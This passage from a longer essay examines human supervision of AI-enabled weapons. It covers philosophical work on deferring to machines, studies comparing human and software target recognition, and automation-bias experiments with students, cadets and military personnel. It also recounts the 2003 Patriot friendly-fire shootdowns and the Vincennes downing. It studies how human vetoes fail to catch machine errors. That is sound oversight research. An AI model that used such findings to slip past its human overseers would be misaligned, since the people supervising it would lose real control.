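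Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Rico Hauswald argues that it can be one in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those found with human authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and argues against an obligation to rely on highly accurate ones. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) take the middle position that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert.

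A supervisor needs to know how much weight to give the machine's output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers two answers. One, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a more reliable machine should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the machine is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion will only make the result worse.

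Lange rejects this in favour of treating the output as one strong reason among others. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The case lies outside the machine's validated domain, which for a weapon is its operating envelope. Untested snow would count.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. The drone has already marked two farm trailers as launchers today.
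- A comparably reliable source disagrees. An observer near the road reports a plumber's van.
- The user has a reason that the machine plausibly didn't consider. A friendly helicopter is due back.

The preemptionist is right about the total number of mistakes, which rose from 50 to 115 in the example above. But the track-record argument treats all mistakes as equally bad and relies on the machine's average performance. Lange's exceptions are cases where the average is a poor guide. Snow and recurring errors suggest that p is higher than usual. The observer and the returning helicopter give the supervisor information that can raise h without raising f.

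Almost any case in war is unusual in some way, so a supervisor who treats every oddity as an exception will have a high f, and the veto may then do more harm than good. Lange admits his account is demanding in practice and thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify for deference by default.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. A layperson can sometimes check an expert's record, because claims that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

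In war, that later check may never happen. If a drone burns a lorry far behind enemy lines, its supervisor may never find out what was inside. Strikes that nobody has investigated, however many there are, don't show how reliable the weapon is, so supervisors have to rely largely on tests that other people ran before it entered service, and on those people's honesty and care. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A supervisor would similarly want to know whether the weapon's manufacturer ran the tests.

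Arguments are less useful here than in Goldman's examples. A layperson watching two experts debate can notice that only one of them answers every objection, but many AI systems, as Lange points out, just return an output. During an attack, the most useful test is probably whether another source with its own view of the target agrees. If two programs have learned from the same images, their agreement may add little evidence.

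### Recognising an object and judging an attack

Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his team did not target her. An autonomous weapon might have attacked her, perhaps lawfully, even if it had correctly identified the girl, the goats and the radio. The soldiers also considered what it would mean to shoot her.

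Even if the law had allowed the attack, a veto would have been false only if the commander also intended weapons to kill children in the girl's position. The supervisor might be better than the machine at guessing what the commander would want in a case nobody had planned for.

Devitt suggests that machines may come to handle many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more thoroughly than people, so the work may not divide neatly into recognition for machines and judgement for people. For example, a weapon might calculate which corner of a building to hit so as to harm the fewest people nearby. Proportionality also requires weighing that harm against the value of the target, which depends on the wider plan. A supervisor at a screen may have no more information about that plan than the software has.

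People's advantage in judging context also depends on having the relevant information. In 1994, US fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but that information didn't reach the controller talking to the fighter pilots. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses the case to show how badly people can misjudge moving targets under time pressure.

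The essay still favored people for moving targets, because computer vision at the time handled unfamiliar scenes poorly. It said a Tomahawk cruise missile was already much more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets. It also argued that if a machine ever proved better than people at identifying moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use it. That argument is hard to reject for recognition, but a machine could identify targets better than people and still attack the girl with the radio.

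An armed force could include this difference in its instructions to supervisors. It might tell them to veto freely when a school bus drives onto the bridge, but not to overrule the radar on whether a distant shape is a tractor or a launcher.

### How accurate are people and machines?

Few published studies test people and targeting software on the same military images, and much of the recent work measures something else. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates publicly available models on military scenes, but it puts cars, buses, tanks and military trucks in a single "vehicle" class. A model could therefore get a perfect score by finding vehicles, without being able to tell which ones are lawful targets.

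Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme, reports that more than half of the software's detections in early trials in Somalia were wrong. Yet during one live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A source can be much less accurate than people on average and still notice what they miss. The best hope for a supervisor who is less accurate than the weapon is likewise to notice something it has failed to detect.

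A model's performance in one place may be a poor guide to its performance in another. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle rather than dusty ground. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on board drones had not been successful. Software trained on large amounts of data about Chinese ships could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time, and fitting it to different drones had also been difficult.

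Manson added that planners expect to tolerate more errors at sea. If every civilian vessel has had time to leave an area, almost anything the weapon finds there will be hostile, so the share of wrongful attacks can be low even if the software is poor at telling ships apart.

The opposite can happen on a busy road. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers, and its software classifies 99% of each type correctly. It will select about 50 launchers and 100 ordinary vehicles. About two attacks in three will therefore be on the wrong target, so an accuracy of 99% doesn't mean that p is 1%.

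*YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6% accuracy at recognising targets in thermal images taken from as far away as 5,000 metres. The paper calls the task "prohibitive" for human vision, which is plausible at that distance, but it gives no results for people trying it.

In the most direct military comparison, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software managed about 60%, and 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by the news site Nordot. The software has had more than two years to improve since, so the figures are a poor guide to which is more accurate today. The sharp drop in snow is probably the more lasting lesson, because it shows how much the weather can affect whether the soldier or the software is more accurate.

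Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures of everyday objects. The models were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, a measure in standard deviations, to compare tasks with different scoring.

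On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In two tasks from the same study, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people using the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people using the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, supervisors will be worst at choosing when to overrule a weapon in the cases where it is better than they are. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

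This is a serious reason not to assume that a human check must improve a good weapon. But it doesn't settle whether a veto is worth having, because most such measures of performance don't weigh one kind of mistake against another. In the example at p = 5%, the weapon alone is right in 95% of cases, and the supervised weapon in 88.5%. The supervisor lowers accuracy but prevents 30 of the 50 wrongful attacks.

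The experiments also differ from supervision because in more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas a supervisor has only a veto. The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. In the only three experiments that divided the task between person and machine in advance, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

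Later work on face recognition suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whose judgement is added to the machine's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine scored 0.958 and the median person 0.815. Combining the machine's judgements with everyone's lowered the average to 0.944, but combining them only with those of people who were not too far behind the machine raised it to 0.975. People who scored as low as about 0.77 alone could still improve the result.

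In that study a fixed rule decided whose judgement to use, so nobody had to tell when they knew better than the machine. An armed force could do something similar. It could plant wrongful targets in exercises, measure h and f for each supervisor and each kind of mistake, and give supervisors a veto only where the results justify it.

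## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Experiments give very different answers. In two simulations of drone strikes, most people changed their answer when a robot disagreed at random. In another experiment, computer labels had no detectable effect on what officer cadets did, whether the labels were right or wrong. The results probably differ partly because participants could check more for themselves in some experiments than in others. Few of these experiments reproduce the supervisor's job, which is to interrupt an attack that will otherwise go ahead.

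### Three ways to miss a mistake

A supervisor can miss a wrongful attack through automation bias, complacency or fading attention. These often occur together, but they have different causes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it can affect people even when they are looking straight at the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that separates two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a plumber's lorry because it is labelled "launcher" on the screen. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a school bus that the software hasn't marked.

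A supervisor who has seen a weapon be right 200 times in a row may become complacent and not check its next choice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So improving a weapon may make its supervisor worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Long spells of passive watching can also make people slow to respond. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, operators whose machines very rarely fail may have trouble working out what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

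Attention also fades over a long watch, even in someone who distrusts the machine and is determined to do well. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied naval work that is especially prone to this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Operators search sonar images of the sea floor for threats, often when short of sleep, and may go through an entire set of images without finding a threat.

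Thirty-six active-duty personnel trained for this work did a realistic version of it in four sessions of up to three hours each, while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, with some false alarms and some misses. The operators' accuracy with the software held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. A tired supervisor might likewise still be able to tell a drainpipe from a launcher, but be worse at knowing when to rely on that impression. The study can't show that the software kept accuracy up, because the operators had it in both late sessions.

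The three problems need different remedies. Reminding supervisors that the weapon makes mistakes might help if they have become complacent, but not if they have been awake for 20 hours. Shorter shifts would help with tiredness, but a rested supervisor can still give too much weight to a label.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People who search images for a particular kind of object miss it more often when it is rare. Smith and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others, which found that people are more likely to stop searching too early when targets are rare. Searchers may also stop after finding one target, or assume that the software has marked them all.

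For a supervisor, the rare objects are the machine's mistakes. The supervisor in the earlier example stopped 60% of wrongful attacks, however common they were. Suppose instead that this share falls to 40% when only 1% of the weapon's attacks are wrongful. Out of 1,000 attacks, the supervisor then stops 4 of the 10 wrongful ones rather than 6. If the supervisor still vetoes 10% of proper attacks, the vetoes are worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least about 25 times as bad as a false veto, up from 16.5 times. False vetoes might fall too, since someone who doesn't expect trouble will probably veto fewer attacks of both kinds.

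Experiments on automation bias often make the machine's mistakes frequent, because participants would otherwise have to sit through hundreds of correct answers to see a few wrong ones. In the drone experiments described next, the advice was random, so bad advice was common.

### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments. In the first, 135 students worked with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 US adults worked online with either an on-screen humanoid or one of two versions of a plainer machine.

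Each participant played the operator of an armed drone in 12 trials:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed up for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians.
2. One of the photographs came back without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed. It did each half the time, regardless of the right answer.
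4. The participant answered again, and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

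| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The students' accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% in the trials where the robot disagreed with them. When the robot agreed, participants in both experiments kept their first answer about 98% of the time.

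The robot's humanlike appearance explains little of this. The plainest machine gave its advice in a text box, and people still changed their answers in 65.1% of the cases where it disagreed. Doubt mattered more, as students who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People who thought the robot more intelligent also changed their answers more often.

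Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to change an initial judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to harm someone than to dissuade them.

The participants weren't soldiers, and the task was nothing like real target identification, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. It tested memory, because participants couldn't tell from the photograph, when they saw it again, whether the people in it were enemies or civilians. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Changing your answer isn't foolish if you are unsure and think your partner is better than you, but these participants were wrong to think so highly of a robot whose record they couldn't check.

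The results therefore apply most directly to a supervisor who has little evidence apart from the machine's verdict. If the screen shows only a box labelled "launcher", the supervisor is in much the same position as the participants. A clear view of the lorry would give the supervisor some evidence to check the label against.

The participants may have caught more mistakes than a supervisor would, because they gave their own answer before hearing the robot's and so had an opinion to defend. A supervisor often first sees a target with the machine's label already on it, and may never form an independent view.

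### Tests with cadets and serving personnel

Military participants have generally been harder to sway than Holbrook's participants, but the tasks have differed. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

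In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages understate the problem, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

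These rates aren't directly comparable with Holbrook's, which cover only cases where the robot disagreed. Still, the gap is large, probably partly because people could look at the aircraft's features rather than rely on memory. Even the civilians usually resisted bad advice. The cadets did better, perhaps because of their training and familiarity with AI, though the survey of the public took place three years earlier.

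The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of their trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, but concede that some people may just have been confident in their first answer.

Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

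The largest of the military experiments also found distrust. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested a replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting. According to the abstract, their two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed the difference.

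Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But being less willing to approve strikes doesn't mean being able to tell wrongful strikes from proper ones.

In an Australian experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Each decision had a right answer. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those that image-recognition software produces. The experiment found no effect from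 the labels.

Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly, but what the stranger was holding often did. In one set of clips, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when he had a camera than when he had a rifle. They therefore made plenty of mistakes that correct labels could have prevented, but there is no sign that the labels helped. With only 81 cadets, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

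Advice seems to have more influence when people must decide whether an attack is worth the harm it may cause. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to others, working without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI.

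In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found a similar influence among people who had known their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 US cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%). When the adviser switched to recommending that civilians be protected, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Since the dilemma had no correct answer, the experiment measures influence rather than error. It also suggests that people may be responding to advice in general, not especially to machines.

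This matters if the machine recognises objects and the person judges the attack, as the previous section considered. Cadets who trust their own eyes about a rifle may be easier to sway when judging proportionality, where they have no picture to check.

Research outside the armed forces also suggests that expertise and the realism of the task affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Five of the other six used paid online workers who had no stake in the task.

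People can also tell good advice from bad, but imperfectly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used a program that recommended manoeuvring left or right. They followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. If we treat each rejection as a veto, they stopped about 43% of the mistakes and 25% of the correct choices. They did better than someone vetoing at random, but still let through more than half the mistakes.

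### What might help, and what it would cost

**Deciding before seeing the advice** should stop the machine's answer from shaping the person's first impression. But Holbrook's participants answered first and still gave way most of the time, so it isn't enough when people have nothing to check the advice against. Neither Holbrook nor Kahn compared it with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it helps. Kahn's participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each first answer. A drone circling a parked lorry can usually wait that long, but a ship's gun facing a missile may not be able to.

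**Displaying how reliable the machine is.** Kahn and colleagues described some sources of advice as extensively tested and others as still being tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a tested source and 4.6% with one still being tested, while the label made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response would have been sensible if the label had been informative, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. A reassuring label on a weapon could be similarly misleading if the weapon was tested in the desert and is being used in snow.

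Warning supervisors that a machine can be wrong may also lead them to ignore correct information. Dobos and colleagues told their cadets that the labels might be wrong, and think this may have led some to disregard the labels entirely. But in Holbrook's experiments, people still followed the robot even though it told them it could make mistakes.

Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people check more carefully when a machine sometimes fails. Smith and colleagues describe a luggage-screening experiment in which people found threats more accurately when the software's false alarms fell on objects that looked noticeably unlike threats. An armed force could plant errors deliberately by inserting false targets into a supervisor's display, as long as it could guarantee that the weapon wouldn't fire at anything real as a result.

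The likely drawback is more false vetoes. Smith and colleagues cite one experiment in which frequent false alarms made people respond less well to a drone system's alerts. In another, people relied less on an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. A supervisor who has just caught the weapon mistaking a farm trailer for a launcher may be too quick to reject what its radar detects an hour later.

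Holbrook and colleagues propose, but didn't test, making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation or showing it only on request. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two related tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters" (a philosophical term for considerations that undermine a belief). Both would add friction to the decision to encourage more critical trust. How much a delay matters depends on the target. In ten seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres, while a parked lorry may not move.

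### Answering a question or interrupting an attack

In most of these experiments, participants only had to answer a question, whereas a real supervisor has to notice unprompted that something is wrong and act before the weapon fires. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could correct anything. These errors may be the most important kind for an on-the-loop weapon.

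Distrust like the Israeli personnel's, which made them reluctant to approve strikes, would hold back a weapon that needs approval, but not one that attacks unless somebody vetoes it. Acting may also be psychologically harder than not acting. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. So a supervisor might feel more to blame for vetoing a shot that would have saved the ship than for failing to stop one that killed civilians.

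Laboratory experiments can overstate or understate how well supervisors catch mistakes. Kahn's survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people perform in the fifth hour of a watch. The experiments also contained so much wrong advice that participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone supervising a weapon that errs once in a hundred attacks. But a bored student or online worker may try less hard than a sailor whose own ship is at risk. Real danger might sharpen a supervisor's attention or, as Holbrook and colleagues suspect, increase reliance on the machine. Their experiments weren't stressful enough to test this.

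Such experiments work well for comparing conditions, for example by showing whether people catch more mistakes with a second camera. They can't show what share of wrongful attacks a particular supervisor would stop. To measure that, an armed force would need exercises as long as a real watch, with rare mistakes and a simulated weapon that attacks unless somebody intervenes. It would have to count only the vetoes that came in time. The sonar study by Smith and colleagues comes closest in its length and choice of participants, but its operators could go back and correct their earlier decisions.

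## Does experience make a better supervisor?

Experience seems to help a supervisor mainly when it includes seeing the weapon make mistakes. Operators who have watched a weapon work correctly for years can come to trust it too much. Trained crews have also mistakenly killed people, some by acting on a machine's incorrect output and others by misreading output that was correct.

"Experience" can mean at least three things here, and each would add something different to a veto.

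- Combat experience helps someone interpret what people are doing. A former infantry soldier may see that the men running out of a building are fleeing rather than attacking.
- Experience of the particular weapon helps someone know how it tends to fail. An operator who has seen a drone mistake farm trailers for launchers will look twice at a "launcher" in a farmyard.
- General experience of AI, such as programming, may make someone more careful about trusting a label on a screen. They would still know nothing about this particular drone.

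A supervisor can have a lot of one kind of experience and none of the others. For example, a veteran may be new to the weapon, and a software engineer may never have seen a rocket launcher.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to measure the effect of general experience with AI. Participants did the aircraft-recognition exercise that the West Point cadets did later. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds that counted.

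They also gave each person a score for "AI background". Familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard about AI from sources such as friends and the news, made up 40% of the score. Another 40% came from experience, such as programming or using applications the person recognised as AI. The last 20% came from two factual questions, which were so hard that only 25 people got both entirely right.

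Horowitz and Kahn expected something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall somewhere in between. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the AI did rise and then fall:

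| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Factual knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they relied on it too much. Someone who changes a quarter of their answers might be correcting a mistake each time. The results at the top end of the scale also come from few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1.

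Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results, more relevant to a supervisor, concerns people who did badly in the practice rounds and then changed an answer on the AI's advice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% were corrections. So knowing more about AI may help people who are weak at a task tell good advice from bad.

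People who were good at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The best performers changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as still being tested, while the description made little difference to the worst performers.

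The later comparison between cadets and the public gives less support to the idea that AI knowledge is what makes a better supervisor. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the AI background score, and the public 0.25. But when Kahn and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was wrong, being a West Point cadet predicted whether a person followed it, while the person's score did not. The analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall, like the one in the earlier survey. Still, the cadets' advantage may have come from something other than AI knowledge, such as military training or a habit of doubt. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed.

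Cadets have little or no operational experience, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers. They also cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, published in 2024 and 2025, in which military participants trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how to use and oversee it. We can't learn much about vetoes from such surveys, because someone can hold sensible views about oversight and still miss a wrongful attack.

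### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. An electronic "friend or foe" query brought no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without its pilot or navigator knowing. The Patriot crew had about a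 minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry says the crew launched the Patriot missile, so they may have mistakenly approved the shot rather than failed to veto it.

The crew had very little evidence that the symbol was wrong. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

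US Central Command found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down less than two weeks later. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains what happened. By the account of Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, commanders had wanted a second look before any further engagement, so Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby. Then:

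1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18.

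Hawley says the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that an unfair judgment made in hindsight. The precaution was meant to give a person more control, but the officer had ordered an attack without realising it.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriots in the war, or 18%, were therefore wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriots defended, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Patriots shot down only about one flight in 20,000, but the share of wrong engagements was high because there were so few missiles to engage. The task force still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriots intercepted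 at least eight of the nine missiles.

Such errors are hard to learn about on the job because they are rare. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, so most of their crews went through the war without shooting at a friendly aircraft.

### Training crews to trust

The British board of inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but they had practised recognising generic threats rather than the particular threats from Iraq, and had not practised recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board task force also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. The task force thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

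The Army's own board was harsher. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board criticising training based on "rote drills" and calling the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Commanders assessed crews on those drills, so crews who performed them well seemed ready for combat. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for this false confidence. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the chain of command.

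More of the same experience would probably not have saved the Tornado. The Army had already used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and gained great confidence in it, although experts have disputed how many Scuds the Patriots hit. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army did not treat them as a warning, and it reduced both the experience level and the training of its crews.

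Testers also knew about the misclassification problem before 2003 because a series of operational tests had shown it. But operator training did not include the finding, so it did not reach the people at the console.

Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about its use of automatic mode. He recalls a senior member of the 2003 investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This makes his analysis harder to dismiss as hindsight, although the account of the conversation is his own. He also says that researchers in his field are good at foreseeing the kinds of error a system will lead people to make, but very weak at foreseeing when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

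Army instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, Hawley wrote, the Army had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. After testing a later version of the software, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, concluded that the Patriot's complexity had exceeded the capabilities and training of its operators.

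### The Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the official investigation found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, supplied accurate altitude data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship.

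People made the decision to fire, so there was no machine's choice to veto. They decided about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The case is relevant here because a supervisor deciding whether to veto would have to read the same kind of screen under the same kind of pressure.

Investigators blamed human error, including stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a highly trained team overlooks evidence that doesn't fit the attack it expects. If they were right, training may have made things worse by making the crew strongly expect an attack.

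Ding puts more weight on the design of the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In the middle of a battle, operators had to take altitude readings at different times and work out the difference in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system in the Vietnam War, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but was overruled. So combat experience might have been most useful at the design stage, if the designers had listened to Jaffe.

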